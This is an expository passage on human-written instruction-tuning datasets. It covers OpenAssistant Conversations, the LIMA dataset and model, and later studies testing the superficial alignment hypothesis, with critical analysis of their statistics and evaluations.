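In *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, Kilcher (2023) announced the first release on 15 April 2023 and said it contained over 600,000 human-generated data points. That figure appears to count both messages and ratings, since the project's paper lists 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings, a total of 622,735. People wrote 152,867 of the messages.

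The messages belong to 66,497 trees in 35 languages, but most of these trees never grew.

| State of the tree | Trees | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10,968 | 92,365 |
| First prompt only, waiting in the lottery | 52,159 | 52,159 |
| Other | 3,370 | 16,919 |
| Total | 66,497 | 161,443 |

Nearly four fifths of the trees consist of one unanswered prompt, and these account for about a third of all messages. So many prompts went unanswered because the lottery protected the volunteers' time by concentrating their replies on a limited number of trees. The unanswered prompts could be useful to someone who wants realistic prompts, but they are not demonstrations. Kilcher and colleagues recommend the complete trees for most purposes, including SFT. These average 8.4 messages, close to the target of nine.

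English and Spanish dominate the collection. The project grew out of an English-speaking open-source community, and well-known figures in Spanish machine learning publicised it. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed, but a small number of them wrote a large part of the data.

### Models trained on the conversations

Kilcher and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on threads from the trees: EleutherAI's Pythia, Meta's LLaMA, and Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They used the rankings to choose which replies the models would learn to imitate, and as preference data for training reward models.

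An early version of the OpenAssistant Conversations paper compared a fine-tuned Pythia model with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model OpenAI then offered developers under the ChatGPT name. People on the project's Discord chat server and on social media chose between the two models' answers. Excluding ties, they preferred the Pythia model's answer in 48.3 per cent of 5,889 comparisons, with a stated margin of error of 1.28 percentage points. By this measure, the volunteer project's model was almost as good as OpenAI's.

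The overall figure hides enormous differences between prompts:

| Prompt | Open Assistant's share of votes, without ties |
|---|---|
| How to perform a summoning ritual | 94.6% |
| A request to act as a regular human | 80.9% |
| How to build a bomb | 71.8% |
| Why Shakespeare is renowned | 49.8% |
| Writing a Python program | 29.6% |
| A question about code the user had written | 11.2% |
| Imagining a world in which time works differently | 7.6% |

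The stated margin reflects the large number of votes, but those votes covered only about 20 prompts. Treating the 20 listed prompts as the sample gives a margin of roughly 12 points, so a slightly different choice of questions could easily have put either model well ahead. Some of Open Assistant's wins, including one for an answer about building a bomb, were also on requests that a cautious assistant would decline. For such requests, popularity is a poor measure of quality and doesn't show that an answer is safe.

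The comparison with ChatGPT tested more than the volunteers' writing, because the Pythia model had also trained on Alpaca, the Stanford dataset used to train the first Dolly model. An OpenAI model had generated Alpaca's answers. The abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS omits the comparison.

A later experiment came closer to testing whether the rankings were useful. Kilcher and colleagues trained one copy of Falcon-40B, a model with 40 billion weights, only on top-ranked Open Assistant threads, and another on a mixture of Open Assistant conversations and five other collections.

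| Part of the mixture | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 29,899 | 33.8% |
| Vicuna, conversations between people and a chatbot | 16,963 | 19.2% |
| Dolly | 14,250 | 16.1% |
| Code Alpaca, programming tasks | 9,510 | 10.8% |
| Questions based on Wikipedia | 9,434 | 10.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 8,351 | 9.4% |

The researchers tested the models in four ways. A set of standard tasks measured knowledge and reasoning, and HumanEval, a test from OpenAI, checked whether programs written by the model worked. OpenAI Evals covered a range of other tasks. For the Vicuna Elo rank, other language models judged the answers, and the researchers converted the verdicts into a chess-style rating. Neither Falcon model beat the other on every benchmark, and the ranking of the wider group of Open Assistant models also varied by benchmark.

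This leaves the value of the rankings uncertain. The two Falcon models differed in the number of examples, the subjects covered, the share of synthetic answers and how strictly the researchers selected the replies. The Open Assistant part of the mixture also differed, because it included the two best-ranked replies to a message and covered 20 languages. A fairer test would train one model on the top-ranked replies and another on the same number of lower-ranked replies to the same prompts. If the first did no better, the rankings would have added little to SFT, though they might still help fit a reward model.

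### The second release and the end of the project

Contributors kept writing after the first release, but Kilcher announced in a video on 24 October 2023 that the project was shutting down. Willison reports in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that the organisers considered it a success because other teams had used the data for training, but they could no longer justify the effort of running the website and its moderation teams.

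Some supporters were angry. In *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a post on the project's GitHub page, JuliaBonita complained that the organisers had promised a revolution and then stopped communicating. A team member replied that the founders all had jobs, companies or other projects, and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to manage Open Assistant. Thousands of people were willing to write or rate messages, but the project also needed a few who would maintain the software and moderate every day.

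The final dataset, OASST2, contains messages written up to 5 November 2023. Its Hugging Face page, OpenAssistant's *oasst2* (2023), dates from 24 December.

| | First release | OASST2 |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 161,443 | 208,584 |
| All trees | 66,497 | 70,642 |
| Complete trees | 10,968 | 13,854 |
| Messages in complete trees | 92,365 | 135,174 |
| Prompts waiting in the lottery | 52,159 | 44,550 |

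The number of trees rose by only 6 per cent, while the number of messages in complete trees rose by 46 per cent. Contributors had worked through part of the queue and made the conversations longer. The balance between languages remained uneven, with English and Spanish making up over two thirds of the messages in complete trees. Korean has 1,635 messages altogether but only 24 in complete trees, and Swedish has 763 but only one in a complete tree.

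Contributors or moderators rejected 19,296 of the 208,584 messages, often because the language tag was wrong. OpenAssistant describes the file of complete trees as free of spam and deleted messages, but its statistics for that file list 4,376 deleted messages. Developers who use the file should check the field that marks deletions before training.

Researchers still use the Open Assistant data, though not always for the assistant replies. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) analyses 22,079 English prompts from the first release, without the replies. It lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. *Chat-Ghosting* (2025) reports tests of programs that predict the rest of a user's message as the user types. The messages to be completed came from the user's side of the conversations, and the earlier turns served as context. The paper describes the data as conversations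 between humans and bots, although volunteers wrote most of the "bot" side.

Forgather's *OpenAssistant Dataset*, the documentation for a tool that trains language models, describes a use closer to the original purpose. The program starts at a first prompt and moves down the tree at random, favouring replies with better quality ratings, until it has a thread to train on. Lower-rated replies still appear in training, but less often, whereas the Falcon model was trained only on top-ranked replies. The documentation is undated, so it doesn't show whether anyone was still training on the trees in 2026.

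## Selecting a thousand examples by hand for LIMA

Open Assistant relied on thousands of volunteers to write new answers. Zhou and colleagues, who worked mainly at Meta, instead collected 1,000 examples, mostly from answers that people had already posted online. They named both the dataset and the model they trained on it LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment".

Zhou and colleagues built the LIMA dataset to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, demonstrations mainly make a base model more likely to continue a question with a helpful answer than with a joke or another question. They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a strong base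 model. They therefore looked for prompts on varied subjects, with answers in one consistent style.

### Answers from public websites

The largest source was Stack Exchange, a network of 179 question-and-answer communities that each cover one subject. Zhou and colleagues discarded five niche communities and divided the rest into 75 on STEM subjects and 99 on other subjects, such as cooking, travel and English. They took 200 examples from each group.

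Stack Overflow, which covers programming, is the most popular Stack Exchange community, so sampling in proportion to size would have selected a great many programming questions. To even out the subjects, the researchers sampled with a temperature of 3. In this technique, a community with n questions usually gets a weight of n^(1/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the weights are proportional to size. At 3, a community with 1,000 times as many questions as another is only 10 times as likely to supply an example.

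Within each community, they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and then the top answer to each. The answer had to meet four conditions:

- Readers had given it a score of at least 10.
- It was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long.
- It did not use the first person ("I" or "my").
- It did not refer to other answers or to the site, with phrases like "as mentioned" or "stack exchange".

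The researchers also removed links, images and most formatting, but kept lists and blocks of code. They used the question's title as the prompt for some examples and its longer description for others. In one example, the prompt asks whether the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, was a one-off or mass produced. The answer explains that it was a heavily customised version of a standard freighter.

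Most of these rules concern how an answer is written. It makes sense to leave out answers with sentences like "I had the same problem last year", which can be true when a forum user writes them but are false when a model imitates them. Only the score has much to do with whether an answer is correct, and only indirectly, because readers may also vote for an answer that is clear or entertaining. Removing the links also removed any sources they pointed to.

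Another 200 examples came from wikiHow, a site with more than 240,000 how-to articles. For each one, the researchers picked one of 19 categories and then an article within it. They used the title as the prompt and the body as the answer, replacing the opening "This article" with "The following answer". The answer to one prompt, "How to be a lazy college student?", has a short introduction followed by numbered steps in three parts. Anyone can write for wikiHow, and Zhou and colleagues trusted the site's moderators to keep the quality high. They describe no fact-checking of their own.

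The researchers treated Reddit differently because its users often give the most votes to jokes and trolling. They chose by hand 150 pieces from r/WritingPrompts, where one user posts a premise and others write the story, including love poems and short science fiction. They also took 70 questions from r/AskReddit, but used these only for testing and without the replies, since the top answers "are not necessarily reliable".

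### Answers written by the researchers

To cover requests that people don't usually post on forums, the researchers split into two groups, A and B, and each wrote 250 prompts based on their own interests or those of their friends. They put 200 of Group A's prompts in the training set and the other 50 in a development set, which they used to choose between versions of the model. They removed some problematic prompts from Group B's set and used the remaining 230 as test prompts.

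The groups had been in close contact before they started, and Zhou and colleagues admit that shared assumptions are visible in the data. Since Group B supplied 230 of the 300 test prompts, the test probably resembles the training data more than questions from strangers would.

The researchers wrote the answers to Group A's 200 training prompts themselves. They tried to keep a uniform tone, and often acknowledged the question before answering it. A request for an interesting fact about geography gets the reply "Here are some interesting facts about geography:", followed by a list. Someone nervous about attending a first academic conference gets a sympathetic opening, five tips and some encouragement. In preliminary experiments, this consistent format generally improved the model. The researchers suspected that it worked like asking a model to think step by step, which leads the model to write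 out its reasoning before answering.

The last 50 examples came from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers chose 50 tasks that involve writing, such as summarising and paraphrasing, took one random example from each, and edited some to match their own style. The paper's introduction includes these among 250 "manually" written examples, so the researchers wrote 200 from scratch.

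### How much text each source supplied

The number of examples from a source is a poor guide to how much text it contributed. The totals and shares below come from multiplying each source's number of examples by the average answer length that Zhou and colleagues report.

| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens | Answer tokens | Share of answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, STEM | 200 | 523 | 104,600 | 15% |
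| Stack Exchange, other | 200 | 530 | 106,000 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 362,200 | 53% |
| Reddit stories | 150 | 274 | 41,100 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | 4,600 | 1% |
| The researchers | 200 | 334 | 66,800 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 685 | 685,300 | 100% |

The researchers' own answers make up a fifth of the examples but only about 10 per cent of the answer tokens. The wikiHow articles make up about 53 per cent of those tokens. Their share in training was somewhat lower, because Zhou and colleagues cut off every text at 2,048 tokens. The articles average 1,811 tokens, so many were probably longer than the limit, and the model presumably never saw how those ended.

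LIMA is a human-written set, but website users, rather than labellers, wrote about 90 per cent of the answer text. OpenAI could revise its instructions when labellers' answers disappointed, whereas Zhou and colleagues could only accept a forum post, reject it or make small edits.

Only part of LIMA was selected by hand. The researchers hand-picked the Reddit stories and wrote some of the answers themselves, but they considered Stack Exchange and wikiHow reliable enough to collect from automatically. Those two sites supplied 600 of the 1,000 examples and about 84 per cent of the answer tokens. For those examples, the researchers used their judgement to choose the sites and write the filters.

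The dataset Zhou and colleagues released has 1,030 training examples because it includes 30 conversations they added in a later experiment. Anyone reproducing the main results has to leave these out. The licence forbids commercial use, and where the source material has a stricter licence, the stricter terms apply. Even so, the dataset's page lists 154 models trained on it.

### Training the model

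Zhou and colleagues started from LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights. They trained it with the ordinary SFT loss, using no preference data and no RLHF. Training ran for up to 15 epochs (passes through the 1,000 examples) in batches of 32, or about 470 weight updates. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, fell steadily to a tenth of its starting value.

The LIMA researchers made two changes to the usual training method. First, they added a token to mark the end of each turn. LLaMA already had a token for the end of a text, but it might have picked up other associations in pretraining, whereas the model would learn the new token's meaning only from the demonstrations. Second, they used a form of dropout, which randomly switches off some of the signals inside a model during training so that it memorises less. The dropout rate rose from zero in the bottom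 layer to 30 per cent in the top one.

LIMA's answers improved during training even as its perplexity on held-out text rose, so the common practice of stopping when perplexity is lowest did not work for it. Zhou and colleagues measured perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples and saw similar trends in models with 7 billion and 30 billion weights. A likely explanation is that perplexity measures how well the model predicts one forum user's exact words, and a good answer can use different ones.

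The researchers had no reliable metric for choosing a version of the model, so they read its answers to the 50 development prompts and picked one from between the 5th and 10th epochs. This was reasonable, but it tied the model more closely to their own taste, because members of the team had also written the development prompts and many of the training answers.

### Comparing LIMA with the assistants of April 2023

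For the main evaluation, crowd workers compared LIMA's response to each of the 300 test prompts with a response from another model. They imagined that they had asked the question themselves and chose which answer was significantly better, or that neither was. The five other models were:

- **Alpaca 65B:** the same LLaMA base model, trained on the 52,000 synthetic answers in Alpaca
- **DaVinci003:** an OpenAI model trained with RLHF
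- **Bard:** Google's assistant
- **Claude:** Anthropic's assistant
- **GPT-4:** OpenAI's strongest model at the time

The researchers collected all the other models' responses in April 2023, so the results show how LIMA compared with the assistants of that month. Zhou and colleagues report these percentages, apart from the last column, which leaves out the ties:

| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither | Other model better | LIMA equal or better | LIMA better, without ties |
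|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 67% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 56% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 44% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 24% |

According to the paper's abstract, LIMA's responses were equivalent to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, Bard's in 58 per cent and DaVinci003's in 65 per cent. These figures include ties, which makes LIMA look closer to the leading assistants than it was. Counted the same way, GPT-4's responses were equivalent to or preferred over LIMA's in 82 per cent of cases.

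A forum post, *MetaAI*, also objects to the word "equivalent", because workers who chose the middle option had said only that neither answer was significantly better. Assuming that the strength of people's preferences was normally distributed, the post estimates that they would have preferred LIMA to GPT-4 in 29 per cent of cases if forced to choose. This is slightly higher than the 24 per cent that comes from dropping the ties.

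The comparisons with DaVinci003 and Bard do not establish which model is better. If each prompt counts as one independent comparison, LIMA's 56 per cent against DaVinci003 has a 95 per cent interval of about 49 to 62 per cent, which includes an even split. Its deficit against Bard could also be due to chance, though only barely. Its lead over Alpaca is far too large to be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 as the judge. The ranking of the five opponents was almost the same, but LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 was much larger. GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answer in 54 per cent of those comparisons and DaVinci003's in 23 per cent. It preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19 per cent of the time.

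The researchers gave 50 of the comparisons to several judges to see how consistent the judgements were. Two judges scored one point if they agreed and half a point if only one of them chose a tie. The average score was 82 per cent between crowd workers, 78 per cent between researchers, and 78 per cent between GPT-4 and the crowd workers. Two people picking among the three options at random would score about 56 per cent, so these scores are above chance but less impressive than they look.

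The researchers also graded 50 randomly chosen LIMA responses without comparing them with another model's. They rated 25 excellent, passed 19 and failed 6 for not meeting the requirements of the prompt. That is a failure rate of 12 per cent, but with so small a sample, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate is about 6 to 24 per cent.

For 43 of those 50 prompts, the training set contained an example with a related format, such as another letter or another request for advice. To the 7 prompts without a related example, the researchers added 13 more, including one asking for a stand-up routine about a power company in the style of George Carlin. LIMA failed 4 of these 20. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it does about as well on unfamiliar kinds of request as on familiar ones. But with so few prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 8 to 42 per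 cent, so the rate could easily be twice as high as on familiar requests.

### Testing diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why such a small set worked, the researchers trained smaller models, all versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, on different datasets and compared them. Each dataset had at least 2,000 examples because training was less stable with 1,000. Each model generated five responses to every test prompt, and ChatGPT graded them for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

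| Training data (2,000 examples) | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 3.83 |
| wikiHow | 3.49 |
| Stack Exchange, unfiltered | 3.33 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the 0.34-point gap between filtered Stack Exchange and wikiHow to the diversity of the prompts, since every wikiHow prompt asks how to do something. But the two sources also differ in subject and style, and the average wikiHow answer is more than three times as long. The researchers acknowledge that other differences may have affected the result. A cleaner experiment would use Stack Exchange alone and compare "how to" questions with a mixture of questions, keeping the length and quality of the answers the same.

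LIMA presents its comparison of filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange data as a test of quality. This comparison is better controlled because both sets come from the same source. Filtering raised the average grade by 0.5 points, but the filters removed short, very long, personal and unpopular answers all at once, so the experiment shows only that they help as a group. Some or all of the gain could come from length and style rather than accuracy.

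ChatGPT's grading instructions make this harder to settle. The descriptions of the six grades include no criterion for accuracy. They reward relevance, completeness and detail, and the top grade calls for headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A detailed, well-organised answer could meet the description of a 6 even if it was full of false statements, so the scores are evidence about how answers are presented. A preference for lists can't explain every result, though, because the model trained on heavily structured wikiHow articles scored below the one trained on filtered Stack Exchange data.

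To test the effect of quantity, the researchers used only filtered Stack Exchange examples and repeatedly doubled the training set from 2,000 to 32,000. ChatGPT's helpfulness grades stayed roughly level. This is good evidence that, for a model of this size, extra examples of the same kind add little to helpfulness as judged by ChatGPT. The test didn't cover sets smaller than 2,000. The larger sets may also have been of lower quality, since choosing the highest-scoring questions first leaves only less popular ones to add.

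Zhou and colleagues infer that more data helps little unless the prompts also become more diverse. That may well be true, but showing it would require increasing the number of examples and the variety of prompts together, which they didn't do.

A later result raises doubts about how much LIMA's careful selection mattered. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on the 1,000 longest answers from Alpaca. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model beat one trained on LIMA's examples in 46.3 per cent of comparisons and lost in 28.3 per cent. The two models' responses were about equally long, so a bias toward long answers in GPT-4's judgments probably doesn't explain the difference. On the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, however, LIMA's examples did better, winning 44.3 per cent of comparisons and losing 36.2 per cent. A selection rule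 that takes seconds to apply can evidently compete with LIMA's, at least on small models and with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Adding thirty conversations and six formats

Each of LIMA's 1,000 examples consists of one prompt and one answer, so none demonstrates a longer conversation. The researchers tested the model in ten live conversations. It often referred correctly to earlier messages, but in six of the ten it failed to follow a request within the first three exchanges.

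They then wrote 10 conversations, adapted another 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and retrained the base model on all 1,030 examples. Afterward, they held 10 more conversations starting from the same prompts.

| Replies in ten conversations | 1,000 examples | 1,030 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 19 | 35 |
| Pass | 8 | 10 |
| Fail | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 42 | 46 |

The failure rate fell from 36 per cent to 2 per cent after the researchers added 3 per cent more examples. The new version was significantly better in seven conversations and tied in three. Replies within a conversation depend on one another, so there are only ten independent cases, but seven wins and no losses would be unlikely by chance. A greater concern is that a live conversation can't be repeated exactly. Whoever typed the user's messages had to respond to what each model wrote, and may have unintentionally made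 things easier for one of them.

In one pair of conversations, the user asks LIMA, as a scientist with a new time machine, where it would go first. The original LIMA chose the Apollo 11 landing. When asked to turn this into a fictional essay, it repeated most of its first answer and added a paragraph about the limits of its time machine. In a later version of the essay, Buzz Aldrin stepped onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong, although LIMA had already mentioned Armstrong's famous first step.

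The version trained on conversations chose ancient Egypt and wrote an actual story. It then suggested a title about alien visitors, who don't appear in the story. When the user pointed this out, its reply acknowledged the mistake and summarised the plot correctly. The added examples had made it much better at holding a conversation, but it could still make mistakes about the content.

The researchers had already seen something similar with formatting. Early versions of LIMA often ignored instructions about how to structure an answer. When asked for a coffee shop marketing plan with five named parts, one version wrote a plan for an invented café in Pittsburgh and used its own headings. When asked to summarise a news article in bullet points, it continued the article instead of summarising it, as a base model might.

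Zhou and colleagues added six examples with structural requirements, such as a product page with three specified sections. These six are part of the final 1,000. The model trained with them wrote a marketing plan under the five headings requested, although the training set contained no marketing plans, and it summarised an article in bullet points. The researchers tried only a few such prompts and did not report a failure rate, so the result is promising but does not show how reliably the model follows structural requirements.

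### Evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis

The conversation and formatting experiments support the hypothesis best. A handful of examples greatly changed the form of the model's answers, and the new behaviour carried over to subjects the examples didn't cover. The base model had probably learned what a conversation is from the web, since thirty conversations are hardly enough to teach it, and the examples probably made that knowledge easier to bring out.

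The size of the dataset also indicates that LIMA got most of its knowledge from pretraining. About 750,000 tokens of prompts and answers can cover only a tiny part of what users ask about, yet LIMA could give a recipe for shakshuka, a North African dish, and write jokes about a Californian power company. But LIMA's reliance on pretraining is nearly inevitable with so few examples, so it doesn't show that a model trained on many more demonstrations, or with RLHF, would learn only format.

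The comparison with Alpaca 65B is the most useful of the five because Alpaca had the same base model as LIMA. Alpaca's loss shows that 52,000 examples are not necessarily better than 1,000, but the two training sets differ in much more than size. A model wrote Alpaca's answers, and LIMA's are about ten times as long, going by the lengths that Zhao and colleagues report. The comparisons with GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 are much weaker evidence about the hypothesis, since those models differed from LIMA in both pretraining and later training. When LIMA lost to GPT-4, the cause could have been a weaker base model, weaker alignment or both.

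The corollary could also be true even if the hypothesis is false. If alignment teaches only format, a small set should be enough, but a small set could also be enough because, for example, the base model picks up new skills quickly from a few examples. Zhou and colleagues also don't say how good a model must be to count as sufficiently tuned. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, find the hypothesis too loosely worded to test, and *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that later training can change more than a model's output format.

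Zhou and colleagues also never tested knowledge directly. They didn't include the untuned LLaMA in their comparisons or give LIMA any benchmark with fixed correct answers. *MetaAI* criticises this omission at length. One commenter replied that human judgement is usually better than benchmarks, whose questions may be badly designed or may have leaked into a model's training data. Another pointed out that alignment training rarely improves general-knowledge test scores. That would be a reason to run such tests. If nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, as the hypothesis holds, LLaMA should score about the same before and after training on LIMA's examples, provided that the untuned model's prompt makes clear what kind of answer to give.

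## Deciding how many examples are needed and whether a model can write them

InstructGPT's set has about fourteen times as many demonstrations as LIMA's 1,000, but its answers are so short that both sets contain roughly the same amount of answer text. LIMA's set is therefore much smaller only when measured by number of examples.

Counting tokens instead of examples also changes which examples seem important. Customers supplied 11 per cent of InstructGPT's training prompts, but the answers to those prompts make up about 23 per cent of the answer tokens because they average 88 tokens, compared with 38 for answers to contractors' prompts.

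Developers need both counts because the number of distinct prompts indicates how wide a range of requests the model will see in training, while the number of tokens is closer to the amount of writing they have to pay for. Neither count shows how much of an answer the model could already predict, but developers can measure this in bits. A code based on the model's own predictions uses −log₂ p bits to record a token to which the model gives probability p. In the earlier example, the model gave "It is Canberra" a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, so recording the answer takes about 3.6 bits, whereas an answer that the model was almost certain to give takes almost none.

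Later tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis use different units too, which accounts for much of their apparent disagreement.

### Counting the tokens that training changes

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of alignment token by token. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and partial answer and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

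They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which Meta trained with both SFT and RLHF. The token the chat model chose was also the base model's first choice at 77.7 per cent of positions, and was among the base model's top three at 92.2 per cent. The other tokens mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". Factual words, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs, were usually the base model's first choice as well. Two other pairs of models, in which the tuned model had only SFT, gave similar results.

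This is good evidence that the base model already had most of the facts in those answers, but weaker evidence that training changed little, because the base model never had to write an answer on its own. At every position, it continued a well-formed answer that the tuned model had begun. Its first choice differed at 22.3 per cent of positions, so if the differences were evenly spread, its own answer would diverge from the tuned model's after four or five tokens on average, and everything after that could be different. The count also gives every token equal weight, although a "cannot" at the start of a reply to a dangerous request determines the rest of the reply.

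Lin and colleagues therefore tried to get the same behaviour from base models without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts a general description of a good assistant and three worked examples before each user request. One example lists sources of renewable energy, one explains how a detective could get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and one responds to someone who wants to torture a friend for stealing money. The researchers restyled the answers to open engagingly, number their points where appropriate and end with a short summary. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

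GPT-4 graded the responses to 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the responses to 200 harmful or provocative prompts for safety. The table gives the average score over all six qualities, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Base model | Simple prompt without examples | URIAL | Tuned version of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
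| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

By this measure, three demonstrations in a prompt did about as well as the developers' full training. But the style of the examples mattered a great deal. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B ordinary examples with plain answers and no description of the assistant, its average was only 3.18. Even its factuality grade was lower, 3.56 compared with URIAL's 4.16. The model may have recalled more when it wrote longer answers, or GPT-4 may have trusted better-presented ones, and the grades don't show which.

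Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL for everything. They accept that coding, mathematics and interactive tasks may still require training.

The results differ for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, repeated the token comparison with a 32-billion-weight reasoning model and much smaller models from the same family. Against a base model with 1.5 billion weights, the rate of disagreement fell to about 20 per cent early in the response, then rose to about 30 per cent and stayed there. The difference in size could explain some of this disagreement but can't easily explain all of it, because a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights agreed closely with the large one throughout. Comparing the large reasoning model with its own base model would be a cleaner test.

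Most of the disagreements were again over words that look like style, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", and they clustered at the beginnings of sentences. But "wait" often starts a check of the previous step. Li and colleagues had the large model begin sentences and a weaker model finish them, and the pair kept 86 to 100 per cent of the large model's performance on four tests of mathematics and science. The large model wrote more than the openings, because it continued until the two models agreed on several tokens in a row. Still, the result suggests that a small number of tokens can determine much of the reasoning. If so, the number of tokens that training changes is a poor measure of how much it has achieved.

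### Scores that keep rising

The tasks that Lin and colleagues set aside are the ones that Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, chose to measure. They trained base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, as far as each dataset allowed, and scored them on benchmarks with checkable answers. The scores followed a power law:

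P = a × D^(1/b)

Here P is the score in per cent, D is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Each doubling of D multiplies the score by 2^(1/b), so a large b means that extra examples help less. Putting their constants for Llama 3 8B into the equation gives these values:

| Task | Full training set | Score at 100 examples | Score at 1,000 | Score at full size | Relative gain per doubling |
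|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 7,500 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 62.4 | 9.5% |
| Questions needing several steps (SubQA) | 2,700 | 20.9 | 28.1 | 31.9 | 9.3% |
| Following instructions, trained on Conifer | 5,000 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 6.0% |
| Following instructions, trained on Dolly | 15,000 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 48.8 | 3.3% |
| Coding | 10,000 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 40.2 | 3.0% |

The fit is only approximate. With 1,000 examples, the model scored 46.5 per cent in maths, close to the curve. On the multi-step test, which had only 100 questions, it scored 36 per cent, well above the curve.

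The two rows for following instructions use the same test, but Conifer's examples improved the score nearly twice as fast as Dolly's. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to quality. They also note that Dolly's prompts, unlike Conifer's, rarely contain the detailed constraints that the test checks for. The faster improvement may therefore come as much from relevant prompts as from good answers.

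To see what the extra examples taught, they had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, while reasoning errors continued to fall. They also compared four versions of Llama 3 8B, from the untrained model to the one trained on the full set. The number of reasoning errors correlated closely with the total number of maths mistakes (r² = 0.98), but so did the number of format errors (r² = 0.93). With so few versions, these correlations add little, and the continued fall in reasoning errors is better evidence of what the extra examples taught.

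The same researchers also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples. It got 14.7 per cent of the maths problems right, compared with 46.5 per cent after training on 1,000 maths examples, although GPT-4o usually rated the LIMA-trained model's answers as better. LIMA therefore isn't a substitute for examples of the task itself. But the maths examples may not have created a new ability. They also taught the model to break a problem into smaller questions, which may have helped it use what it already knew. Testing Llama 3 8B without either kind of training, but with a few worked problems in its prompt, would help to show which explanation is right.

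Zhou and colleagues had not tested the part of the hypothesis about knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended, such as Miley Cyrus having the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They trained the model on direct questions about the events, then asked questions that required a further step, such as who the artist's father is. Accuracy on these multi-step questions rose from 12 to 37 per cent. In a version of the model that had already been trained on other multi-step questions, it rose from 27 to 55 per cent.

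SFT can therefore add facts that a model can use to answer a new question. Raghavendra and colleagues treat this as evidence against the claim that a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining. But Zhou and colleagues had written "almost entirely", which is compatible with SFT adding a hundred facts.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to replace these loose terms with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, when the program can use the model's weights for free:

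C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P a program. Alignment is superficial under this definition if a short program that uses the model can score highly on a task that would need a very long program without it.

Nobody can calculate the minimum program length, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the shortest one they found for each score. Some programs put a compressed prompt in front of the question. Others contain compressed training examples, which the program unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model. Others store a small set of additional weights. Every result is an upper bound on the minimum, because a shorter program might exist.

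Very little information was often enough to raise scores substantially. The untuned models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), most of it the script's code, brought Olmo 3 32B, an open model, to 72.2 per cent. With about 151 kilobytes, the model reached 78.4 per cent. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

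The researchers also ran the search on an untrained, randomly initialised copy of Olmo 3 7B. Its best score on GSM8K was 1.1 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent for the pretrained model. Pretraining evidently supplied most of what the task required.

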